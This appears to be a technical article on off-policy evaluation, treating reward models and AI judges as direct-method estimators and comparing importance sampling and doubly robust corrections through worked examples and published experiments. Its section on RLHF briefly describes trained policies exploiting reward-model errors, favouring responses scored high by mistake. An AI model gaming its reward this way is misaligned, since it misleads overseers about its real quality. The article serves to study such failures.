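# Reward models as direct-method estimators: extrapolation error and doubly robust correction

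## Estimating the value of a policy from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would perform, using records that a different rule produced. Its methods come from survey statistics, medicine and online advertising, and researchers now apply them to language models, whose training and testing rely heavily on predictions of quality. These predictions usually come from a reward model, a learned function that scores a response to a prompt. Developers average the scores over a new model's responses to estimate how good the model is. Statisticians call this the direct method. The estimate can be badly wrong when the new model's responses differ from those the reward model learned from, and the error can't be seen from the scores alone. Doubly robust estimators add a correction based on the reward model's observed errors. This correction removes the bias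 under some conditions but can add a lot of noise.

Estimating a policy's value from another policy's data is difficult because the data contain outcomes only for the actions that were taken. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) gives the examples of advertising and health care. A website owner learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement shown, and a clinic learns how a patient fared on the treatment given, but neither learns what would have happened with the alternatives. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for AI systems, where human reviewers have rated an older model's responses and the overseer wants to know how a newer model would do without paying for another round of reviews.

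A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are responses. A policy's value is its average reward. The logging policy produced the recorded data, and the target policy is the one whose value the overseer wants to estimate. The propensity of an action is the probability that the logging policy took it. Overlap is the degree to which the logged data contain the actions the target policy takes.

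Suppose the log holds $n$ records, each with a situation $x_k$, an action $a_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Write $\mu(a|x)$ for the propensity, $\pi(a|x)$ for the probability that the target policy takes the same action, and $r^*(x,a)$ for the true average reward. The quantity to estimate is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a|x)\, r^*(x,a).$$

The literature calls this one-step setting, in which an action has no effect on the next situation, a contextual bandit.

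### Three estimators

The direct method (DM) fits a function $\hat r(x,a)$ to the logged rewards and puts it in place of the truth:

$$\hat V_{\rm DM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a|x_k)\,\hat r(x_k,a).$$

If $\hat r$ matches $r^*$ on the actions the target policy takes, the estimate is right on average. It also varies little, since no single record can move it far. But Dudík and colleagues observe that people usually fit $\hat r$ without knowing the target policy, so the fit may be poor in the regions that matter for that policy, even if it is good elsewhere. Extrapolation error is a model's error on actions that are rare or absent in its training data.

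Importance sampling (IS), which many papers call inverse propensity scoring, uses no model of rewards. It reweights the rewards in the log:

$$\hat V_{\rm IS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, r_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\pi(a_k|x_k)}{\mu(a_k|x_k)}.$$

The ratio $w_k$ is the importance weight. An action that the target policy takes 30% of the time and the logging policy took 10% of the time has a weight of 3. The logging policy takes action $a$ with propensity $\mu(a|x)$, which cancels the denominator of the weight. The action's expected contribution is therefore $\mu \times (\pi/\mu) \times r^* = \pi r^*$, the same as its contribution to the target policy's value. This requires a positive propensity for every action the target policy can take, and the recorded situation must account for any link between the choice of action and the reward.

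Importance sampling can have high variance when the logging policy rarely took an action that the target policy is likely to take, because a few records then get very large weights. Analysts often track this with the effective sample size, $(\sum_k w_k)^2 / \sum_k w_k^2$, which is the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones.

The doubly robust estimator (DR) starts from the direct method and adds an importance-weighted average of the residuals, a residual being the observed reward minus the prediction:

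$$\hat V_{\rm DR} = \hat V_{\rm DM} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\big(r_k - \hat r(x_k,a_k)\big).$$

If the reward model is right, its residuals average zero for every action. The weighted residuals then also average zero, even if the weights are badly wrong, so the direct method's estimate stays correct. If the reward model is wrong but the propensities are right, the weighted residuals estimate the average of $r^* - \hat r$ over the target policy's actions, by the same cancellation as before. That average is exactly the amount missing from the direct method's estimate, so adding it corrects the estimate. When both the reward model and the propensities are inexact, the remaining bias comes from the product of their errors.

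Doubly robust estimation is also used in surveys, where some of the people contacted never reply. A pollster can estimate each person's probability of replying from age, sex and income and weight the replies by its inverse, or can use the same facts to predict the missing answers. A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods and is accurate if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) notes that the formula reduces to importance sampling when the reward model always predicts zero, and to the direct method when the weights are zero. The paper's analysis assumes that the reward model is fitted on separate data, such as one half of a split log. If the model is instead fitted on the same logged rewards used for the correction, its residuals are smaller than its errors on new data, so the correction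 is too small.

### How a reward model becomes a direct method

Reward models for language models learn mostly from comparisons. People often find it much easier to compare two candidate responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The survey takes its title from the standard training procedure, RLHF for short, in which developers fit a reward model to human preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a classical model of paired comparisons, assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the probability of winning depends only on the gap:

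$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

To build the scoring function, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small one that returns a single number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the loss for one comparison as $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore adjusts the model most in response to pairs that it orders wrongly.

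The comparisons cover responses that some earlier model wrote, so this procedure does not involve the policy that the scores will later assess. To assess a new model, a developer draws prompts, samples a response to each from it and averages the scores. This is the direct method's formula with random samples in place of the sum over all actions. Bhargava and colleagues describe fitting the model in their direct method as analogous to reward-model learning in RLHF.

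The function $\hat r$ need not come from Bradley-Terry training. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards generative reward models, which write a critique or a chain of reasoning as part of the evaluation, and towards rubrics that structure the assessment. Many developers use an AI model as a judge to score outputs in place of a costly evaluator. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) defines the direct method for language models as the average of such judge scores over the newer model's responses. The judge may never have seen the logged data, but the log is still useful for measuring the judge's error because it holds trusted labels, the costly scores that are treated as the truth (papers call them gold or oracle labels).

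| Estimator | What it needs | How it fails | Counterpart in AI training and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | Accurate predictions on the target policy's outputs | Bias, without warning, on outputs that were rare in training | Average reward-model or judge score over a new model's outputs |
| Importance sampling | Correct propensities and good overlap | High variance when a few records carry most of the weight | Human feedback on an older model's outputs, reweighted towards the new model |
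| Doubly robust | Accurate predictions or correct propensities | Bias if both are wrong; high variance if weights are large and predictions poor | Judge scores corrected by weighted residuals from trusted labels |

Developers can also reweight human feedback one step earlier, when they fit the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes weighting old comparisons by how likely the current policy is to produce the responses in them, which avoids the cost of collecting new ones.

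### Where the mapping is loose

The scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have an arbitrary zero for each prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score for another leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine where zero should be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition. An average score of 1.7 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another policy's average on the same prompts, because the arbitrary constants cancel in the difference. The paper that introduced InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shifts all scores by a single constant so that responses written by the human labelers average zero. On similar prompts, a policy's average score can then be read as its advantage over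 the labelers, though the zero for any one prompt remains arbitrary. Reward models trained on labels of "correct" and "incorrect" return a probability, so their zero is fixed.

Comparison data also contain no observed reward from which to subtract a prediction. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how often a response from the target policy would beat one from the policy that wrote the logged responses. All three estimators then apply to preference data. The direct method averages the predicted probability of a win, importance sampling reweights the recorded wins, and the doubly robust estimator's residual is the recorded result (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability.

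A larger gap concerns what people do with the estimate. In off-policy evaluation someone hands over a target policy and asks for its value. RLHF searches for the policy with the highest direct-method estimate, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\rm ref}).$$

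Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. This kind of search favours any response with a high score, including those scored high by mistake, so an estimator that is harmless when it is only used to report a policy's value can do damage as a training objective. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

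In another respect, the AI case is easier than the classical one. Off-policy evaluation usually assumes that nobody can run the target policy, just as a hospital cannot go back and treat last year's patients differently. A language model can answer last year's prompts cheaply, but a trusted label for each answer is expensive. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, build their framework on this distinction between missing actions and missing labels. An evaluator who cannot rerun the model has only the log and must reweight it, while one who can rerun it may score fresh responses with a judge, or combine those scores with weighted residuals from the log. Fresh responses do not remove the extrapolation problem, because the relationship between judge scores and trusted labels is still estimated from the old policy's outputs. However, the evaluator can now choose which new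 outputs to send for labelling, and will know the propensities exactly if the choice is random.

Usage logs pose a further problem when people choose which model to use. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model with that style and also rate its summaries generously. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show that raw comparisons of logged scores then mix different groups of users, and that reweighting by recorded facts can't fix this if the taste went unrecorded. Their method replays each model on stored prompts to get outputs, and uses a small experiment that assigns models at random to get unbiased scores. They prove that these two sources together determine each model's value, and the large log only reduces estimation error. The proof covers single-round exchanges. It still requires overlap, but now the replayed outputs must fall within the range of outputs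 that the experiment scored. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, get similar protection from crowdsourced ratings, where the platform assigns texts to readers at random.

Importance weights can also become very large or very small for long text. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. If the new model gives each token in a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the old one did, the weight is about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. Xiang and colleagues also point out that many commercial models do not provide these probabilities.

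Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Lin and colleagues expect the overlap assumption to cause little trouble for text, partly because developers often fine-tune a model on the relevant kind of text before optimizing it, whereas Xiang and colleagues treat weak overlap as the normal condition. The disagreement is partly about different things. The formal assumption rules out only propensities of exactly zero, which a language model rarely assigns, but a propensity of one in a billion satisfies it and is still useless with a thousand records. Some of the resulting variance is also unnecessary. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) describes the limiting case, in which the action has no effect on the reward. A plain average of the logged rewards would then be correct, yet the weights still vary wherever the policies differ. Two models that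 express the same content in different words come close to this case.

### A worked example

Take one prompt with three possible responses, each with a fixed true reward.

| Response | Logging probability | Target probability | Importance weight | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.60 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

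The reward model predicts the rewards of A and B exactly but overestimates the reward of C, which the logging policy almost never produced, by 0.7. The target policy's true value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.35. The direct method uses the predicted reward of 0.9 for C instead of the true 0.2, so it estimates 0.77. A developer who checked the reward model on the logging policy's responses would find a mean error of only 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 and have good reason to trust it, even though the mean error on the target policy's responses is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

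Training against this reward model would produce a policy much like the target. The KL-penalized objective is maximized by the policy that gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}$. With the logging policy as the reference and $\tau = 0.08$, the trained policy gives C a probability of 0.64. Compared with the logging policy, its predicted value rises from 0.54 to 0.78, but its true value falls from 0.52 to 0.33.

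A simple way to try to correct the estimate is to add the average residual on the logged responses, without weights. Prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted labels with many predictions, does this in its basic form, and it is sound when the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution. Here it moves the estimate only from 0.77 to about 0.76, because C makes up 2% of the log.

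The doubly robust estimator gives C its proper weight. With 100 logged responses, each appearance of C changes the estimate by 30 × (0.2 − 0.9) / 100 = −0.21. C appears twice on average, which lowers the estimate from 0.77 to the correct 0.35, but the number of appearances varies between logs. There is a 13% chance that C never appears, which leaves the estimate at 0.77. One appearance gives 0.56 and three give 0.14. About 14% of the time, C appears four or more times and the estimate is negative, even though no response has a negative reward.

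Double robustness protects against bias but doesn't protect against variance. The standard deviation of the doubly robust estimate is about 0.29, against 0.085 for plain importance sampling, which is also right on average. The bad reward model causes the difference, because importance sampling multiplies C's reward of 0.2 by 30, while the doubly robust estimator multiplies C's residual of 0.7 by 30. Dudík and colleagues (2015) show that, in general, part of the doubly robust estimator's variance grows with the square of the reward model's error, while the corresponding part for importance sampling grows with the square of the reward. If the model had predicted 0.3 for C, the doubly robust standard deviation would have been 0.042, about half that of importance sampling. In this example, the two standard deviations are equal when the model's error on C is about 0.2.

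Effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, can also mislead here. Given the weights in the table, 100 logged responses should have an effective sample size between 5 and 6, which is low enough to cast doubt on the estimate. But in a log without C, the largest weight is 1.07 and the effective sample size is about 49, even though the log is missing the response that matters most. The average weight is a better clue, since it should be close to 1 and would be about 0.41 in this case.

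Xiang and colleagues report the same collapse in a simulation with 1,000 labelled records, 2,000 unlabelled outputs from the target policy and 200 repetitions. When they set the two distributions far apart, nearly all the weights were close to zero, so the correction term almost disappeared and the doubly robust estimate was roughly the same as the direct method's. They propose giving a labelled response more weight the closer its meaning is to that of the responses the new model writes. In their simulation, this gave the lowest error of the methods they compared. The method still needs labelled responses on which the judge makes the relevant mistake. In a log that contains only A and B, every residual is zero, so the correction is zero whatever the weights, and the overseer would have to obtain a trusted label for C.

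## The 2011 contextual bandit experiments and the errors of each estimator

Statisticians used doubly robust estimation for missing data long before anyone used it to evaluate policies. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace it to Horvitz and Thompson, who in 1952 weighted survey answers by the inverse of each person's chance of selection. In 1976 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman combined such weights with a model's predictions, and in 1994 Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently proposed a more general version for regression with incomplete data. In 2011 Dudík and colleagues applied the method to contextual bandits and worked out how the estimate behaves when the reward model and the propensities are both somewhat wrong. Most earlier theory concerned very large samples or relied on modelling assumptions.

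### Bias and variance

Let $\Delta(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) - r^*(x,a)$ be the reward model's error. The propensities $\mu(a|x)$ may also be estimated, so let $\hat\mu(a|x)$ be the estimate and $\delta(x,a) = 1 - \mu(a|x)/\hat\mu(a|x)$ be its relative error, which is zero when the estimate is exact. Suppose the analyst fitted both models on separate data.

For a given action, the direct-method part of the doubly robust estimate contributes $\pi\hat r = \pi(r^* + \Delta)$. The logging policy takes the action with probability $\mu$, and the correction is then $\pi/\hat\mu$ times a residual that averages $-\Delta$. The correction therefore contributes $-\pi(\mu/\hat\mu)\Delta = -\pi(1-\delta)\Delta$, and the two parts add up to $\pi(r^* + \delta\Delta)$. The same steps for the other estimators give

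$$\text{Bias}_{\rm DM} = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta], \qquad \text{Bias}_{\rm IS} = -\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta\, r^*], \qquad \text{Bias}_{\rm DR} = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta\,\Delta],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over situations and the target policy's actions. Suppose the reward model predicts 0.7 for an action whose true reward is 0.5, and the analyst estimates its propensity as 0.125 when it is really 0.1. Then $\Delta$ and $\delta$ are both 0.2. For this action the direct method is 0.2 too high, importance sampling is 0.1 too low, and the doubly robust estimate is only 0.04 too high.

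The product can still be larger than the direct method's error, because $\delta$ has no lower limit. If the analyst had estimated the propensity as 0.02, $\delta$ would be −4 and the doubly robust estimate would be 0.8 too low, four times the direct method's error. The correction increases the error whenever the estimated propensity is below half the true one. More data of the same kind does not fix this. In their later paper, Dudík and colleagues (2015) prove a bound on the doubly robust estimator's error that shrinks as the log grows, but only down to the product of the limits on the two models' errors.

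The variance is simplest for a target policy that always picks the same action in a given situation, with exact propensities. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the reward around its average. With every quantity taken at the target policy's action,

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\rm DR}) = \mathrm{Var}_x[r^*] + \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\,\Delta^2\right].$$

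The doubly robust estimate varies because situations differ, rewards are noisy, and the reward model makes errors that the correction must remove. Small propensities magnify the noise and the model's errors. In the variance formula for importance sampling, $(r^*)^2$ replaces $\Delta^2$. The direct method's variance is only $\mathrm{Var}_x[\hat r]$, since the method does not use the logged rewards once the model is fitted.

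If an action has a propensity of 0.05 and a reward that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the reward noise contributes 0.25/0.05 = 5 to the variance of both importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator. Importance sampling adds another 19 × 0.25 = 4.75, while the doubly robust estimator adds only 19 × 0.01 = 0.19 if its reward model is off by 0.1. A good reward model therefore roughly halves the variance, and even a perfect one could do little better. If the propensities are inexact, the noise and model-error terms are also multiplied by $(\mu/\hat\mu)^2$, so a propensity estimate that is a fifth of the true value makes them 25 times larger.

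### Two experiments with known propensities

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators against known values by turning nine public classification datasets into bandit problems. The datasets had 4 to 26 classes and 214 to 20,000 examples. Each action was a choice of class label, with a loss of 1 if the label was wrong and 0 if it was right. They split each dataset in half and used one half, with all labels visible, to train a classifier and fit a linear model of the losses. The classifier was the target policy, and its error rate on the other half, the test set, was the value to estimate. They then drew one label at random for each test example and revealed only whether that label was right. They repeated this random draw 500 times.

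| Dataset | Examples | DM bias | DR bias | DM RMSE | IS RMSE | DR RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 214 | 0.147 | 0.001 | 0.147 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| Ecoli | 336 | 0.129 | 0.002 | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.101 |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 0.193 | 0.007 | 0.193 | 0.099 | 0.076 |
| Pendigits | 10,992 | 0.208 | 0.000 | 0.208 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 0.213 | 0.001 | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.030 |

Across all nine datasets, the direct method's bias ranged from 0.063 to 0.281, while the bias of importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator never exceeded 0.007. The doubly robust estimator had a lower root-mean-square error (RMSE) than importance sampling on seven datasets, tied on one and was slightly worse on Pendigits. The direct method's RMSE equals its bias because the repetitions changed only which labels were revealed, and the direct method does not use the revealed labels. It had a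 lower RMSE than importance sampling on the two smallest datasets. Half of Glass is 107 examples, and with six classes the random label matches the classifier's choice in only about 18 of them, so importance sampling has few examples to reweight.

The gap was larger when the estimates were used to train a classifier. Importance sampling assigns a loss of zero to every label that was not revealed, whereas the doubly robust method uses the model's prediction. With one learning algorithm, switching from importance sampling to the doubly robust method reduced the error rate on the Optdigits dataset from 64% to 9%. The doubly robust method did better on all nine datasets with both learning algorithms.

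In their other experiment, they estimated the average number of visits to an internet portal from records of about 3.9 million browser cookies, each described by some 5,000 yes-or-no features. The true average was 23.8. They made the chance of observing a user's visits depend on those features, so a plain average of the observed visits would be biased. This is a bandit problem with two actions, observing a user or not, and a target policy that observes everyone. They drew 100 subsamples at each size, with sizes ranging from roughly 400 to 190,000 users. On average, the doubly robust estimator's RMSE was 13.6% lower than importance sampling's because its variance was lower. They did not report results for the direct method on this problem.

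These results support the variance formula, but they test double robustness only when the propensities are correct. The experimenters set the propensities, so $\delta$ was zero throughout. Overlap was also good in the classification experiment, since every label had the same chance of selection and no importance weight exceeded 26. The direct method failed there because a linear model fitted the losses poorly, not because the relevant labels were missing from its training data.

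### When both models are wrong

Kang and Schafer had already examined the case that the 2011 experiments left out. In their simulation, four independent normal variables determine both a person's outcome and the chance that the outcome is observed. Half the outcomes are missing, and the mean of the observed outcomes is 200, while the true mean is 210. The analyst sees only distorted versions of the four variables, such as exponentials and cubes, and fits the usual linear and logistic models to them. Both models appear to fit well. In one sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and each wrong model's fitted values had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model. The table gives the RMSE over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people.

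| Propensity model | Outcome model | Regression alone (DM) | IS | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.17 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.17 | 12.10 | 1.49 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.72 | 12.10 | 157.21 |

One correct model is enough, as expected from theory. When both are wrong, the doubly robust estimate has an RMSE about 90 times that of the regression it was meant to correct. The estimate also gets worse with more data; its RMSE was only 12.96 in samples of 200. A larger sample is more likely to include someone whose outcome was observed despite a tiny estimated propensity. When Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reran the simulation, they found one person with an estimated propensity below 1/17,000. In a sample of 1,000, a residual of −10 for that person would move the estimate by −170. Such cases don't fully explain the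 error, because the median absolute error was also higher, at 5.32 against 1.15 for the regression. Kang and Schafer tried several other doubly robust designs. The best, which grouped the propensities into five bands and added the bands to the regression, had an RMSE of 2.10, still above the original regression's 1.72.

Robins and his co-authors had helped develop the method, and they agreed that highly variable weights make it unreliable. But they attributed the regression's success to luck. The outcomes contained almost no noise, and the straight line fitted to the observed people happened to extend well to missing people unlike any of them. To show this, they swapped the data, hiding the observed outcomes and revealing the missing ones. The regression then had more bias and a larger mean squared error than every doubly robust estimator in the comparison. An analyst with real data usually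 can't tell which situation applies, because the weights leave too little information to check. Robins and colleagues therefore recommend either making no estimate or reporting how the estimate changes under different models. They also favour estimators that always give values within the range of possible outcomes, for example by dividing by the sum of the weights.

### Smaller weights, better-placed predictions and blends

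A common repair is to limit the weights in the correction. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, derive two ways of doing so by minimizing upper bounds on the mean squared error:

$$\hat w_{\rm clip} = \min(\lambda, w), \qquad \hat w_{\rm shrink} = \frac{\lambda\, w}{w^2 + \lambda}.$$

Clipping follows if the analyst assumes only that the reward model's errors cannot exceed 1. The shrinkage formula comes from a bound that accounts for the model's fit. It reduces very large weights more than clipping does, bringing them close to zero. With $\lambda = 100$, a weight of 10 becomes 5, a weight of 30 becomes 3 and a weight of 1,000 becomes 0.1. In both formulas, $\lambda = 0$ gives the direct method and a very large $\lambda$ gives the ordinary doubly robust estimator.

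Smaller weights bring back some of the reward model's bias. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the doubly robust estimate had no bias and a standard deviation of 0.29. Clipping C's weight from 30 to 10 cuts the standard deviation to about 0.10 but adds a bias of 0.28, so the RMSE hardly changes. The best limit, about 20, lowers the RMSE only to 0.24. Clipping helps much more when the reward model is good, because the discarded part of the correction is then mostly noise.

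Su and colleagues choose $\lambda$ to minimize the estimated variance plus the square of an estimated bound on the bias. They tested their method in 108 conditions built from nine classification datasets, and it had lower error overall than the direct method and the ordinary doubly robust estimator. Neither of its two formulas, clipping and shrinkage, was always better than the other. With $\lambda$ tuned in hindsight and one choice of fitted reward model, clipping was significantly better in 55 conditions and shrinkage in 29. Without a reward model, shrinkage was better in 51 conditions and clipping in 21.

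Another approach changes how the reward model is fitted and keeps the importance weights as they are. The variance formula shows which of the model's errors add most to the variance, so Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, fit the model to minimize that variance directly. For a target policy that always picks one action, this becomes a regression on the records where the logging policy took that action, with each squared error weighted by $(1-\mu)/\mu^2$. A record with a propensity of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with a propensity of 0.05 gets a weight of 380. This weighting makes the model more accurate on rare actions and less accurate on common ones.

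They repeated the nine-dataset benchmark with five logging policies that were increasingly different from the target policy. On Pendigits, the ordinary doubly robust estimator's RMSE rose from 0.006 to 0.044 as the mismatch grew, while theirs rose from 0.004 to 0.019. Su and colleagues had less success with this fit. With the ordinary doubly robust estimator, it was statistically as good as the best option in 65 of their 108 conditions, compared with 90 for a regression weighted by the importance weights. It did even worse with shrinkage, and they conclude that different estimators may need different reward models.

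Blending suits sequences of decisions, where a record's weight is a product over all its steps and can become very large. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a perfect model leaves random residuals, which such weights can magnify until the doubly robust estimate is worse than the model alone. Their estimator, MAGIC, computes estimates that use importance weights for the first steps and the model's predictions for the rest, with the number of weighted steps ranging from none to all. It averages these estimates in the proportions that minimize estimated variance plus squared bias. It estimates the bias of each one by its distance from a confidence interval around a fully weighted doubly robust estimate. When data are scarce, the interval is wide, so the model appears unbiased and makes up most of the average.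 As the interval narrows, a wrong model's share shrinks. In their simulations, MAGIC generally matched or beat the better of the model and the weighted estimate, though it did somewhat worse than the model on a problem where the model was accurate.

### Large errors where overlap is thin

The bias of the doubly robust estimator is the average of the product of the reward model's error and the relative error in the propensity. A reward model and a set of propensities can therefore each be accurate on most responses and still give a poor estimate if they are wrong on the same ones. This is likely where overlap is low, because the reward model has few examples there and a small absolute error in a small propensity is a large relative error.

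In the earlier example, the logging policy produced response C 2% of the time and the reward model overrated it by 0.7. If the analyst puts C's propensity at 1%, $\delta$ is −1 and the doubly robust estimate averages −0.07 instead of the true 0.35. This error is as large as the direct method's but in the opposite direction. If the analyst puts the propensity at 4%, the estimate averages 0.56. Recording the exact probabilities avoids this bias but not the high variance.

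If the logging policy never produces C, $\delta$ equals 1 and the doubly robust estimate keeps all of the direct method's bias. Clipping does not help because there is no weight on C to limit, and giving rare responses more weight in the regression does not help because the logged data contain no examples of C. Blending also fails because it detects the model's bias using the doubly robust estimate, which contains the same error.

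## Robot control from recorded data: how extrapolation error arises

For actions missing from the log, even a doubly robust estimate depends entirely on the model's predictions. Research on robot control shows how bad these predictions can be. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) trained simulated robots from fixed recordings and introduced the term extrapolation error.

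### Value functions and their training targets

A robot makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. The model therefore has to predict the total of all later rewards. A value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total if the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.99 in these experiments.

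Each record covers a single step and contains the situation, the action, the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. The training algorithm adjusts $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

The reward comes from the data, but the second term is the network's prediction for the action the current policy would take next, and that action may not appear in the recording. An error in that prediction enters the target for a recorded action, then spreads to the targets for earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every update adds a new overestimate of 0.1 to its target, the value estimates end up 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 too high.

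The algorithm in the experiments, DDPG, has a second network that chooses the actions. It learns to choose those with the highest predicted value.

### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, from three kinds of recordings, each with about a million steps. These offline agents collected no data of their own.

| Recording | How the researchers made it | Result for the offline agent |
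|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | They trained one agent with a lot of random noise added to its actions and kept every step | Worse than the agent that collected the data, with very unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | Two agents trained side by side on the same data, but only one of them acted | Worse than the acting agent in every trial, with diverging value estimates |
| Imitation | A trained expert controlled the robot | Failed to learn, with rapidly diverging value estimates |

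The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the two agents used the same algorithm and data and differed only in their random starting weights. The acting agent's value estimates stayed stable because when it overrated an action, it tried that action and the poor outcome entered the data. The offline agent overrated different actions, which neither agent tried, so the data did not correct those estimates. In the imitation experiment, the agent had a million examples of expert behaviour but soon switched to other actions whose values it overestimated.

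DDPG can learn from recordings that cover the possible actions well. It learned two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent design on 57 Atari games with a different algorithm. The passive agent again generally failed to learn, and on average the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations. The researchers then trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets. This stopped the overestimation, but the passive agent still did badly except in easy games such as Pong. In a stricter test, they froze a trained agent and continued training an exact copy on data the frozen agent generated. The copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. They conclude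 that computing targets from the network's own estimates amplifies the failure but doesn't cause it. They attribute the failure mainly to the network's extrapolation from a fixed set of data, and they found the same effect in purely supervised training.

### Three causes

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute extrapolation error to absent data, model bias and training mismatch. If the data contain nothing similar to an action, its estimated value can be arbitrarily wrong. Model bias arises when outcomes are partly random, because a finite recording gives the wrong frequencies for what happens next. If an action appears only once, for example, training treats its recorded outcome as certain. Training mismatch can occur even with plenty of data. The loss gives every recorded step equal weight, so the network becomes most accurate on the actions common in the recording, which may not be the ones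 the new policy takes. Reweighting the loss can reduce only this last problem.

The paper's appendix gives an example of absent data with two situations, two actions and no neural network. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first situation, and everything else earns nothing. The recording shows perfect behaviour, with action 1 taken in the first situation, which leads to the second, and then action 0, which leads back. The method estimates an action's value in any situation by averaging over recorded uses of that action, with more weight on similar situations. Since each action appears only once, its value is the same everywhere, at 5.26 for action 1 and 4.74 for action 0 with a discount factor of 0.9. Both values are correct for the recorded steps, but because action 1 has the higher value, the agent also chooses it in the second situation, where it earns nothing.

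### Why the error looks confident

Training reduces the network's error only on recorded actions. Many different functions fit those actions equally well, so the predictions for unseen actions depend largely on the form of the network.

The Hopper networks used ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, so each network computed a function made of linear pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on curved functions and found that the predictions became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range. They proved that this happens for very wide two-layer networks. The networks could extrapolate a linear function correctly if the training data covered enough directions, but failed on most curved ones.

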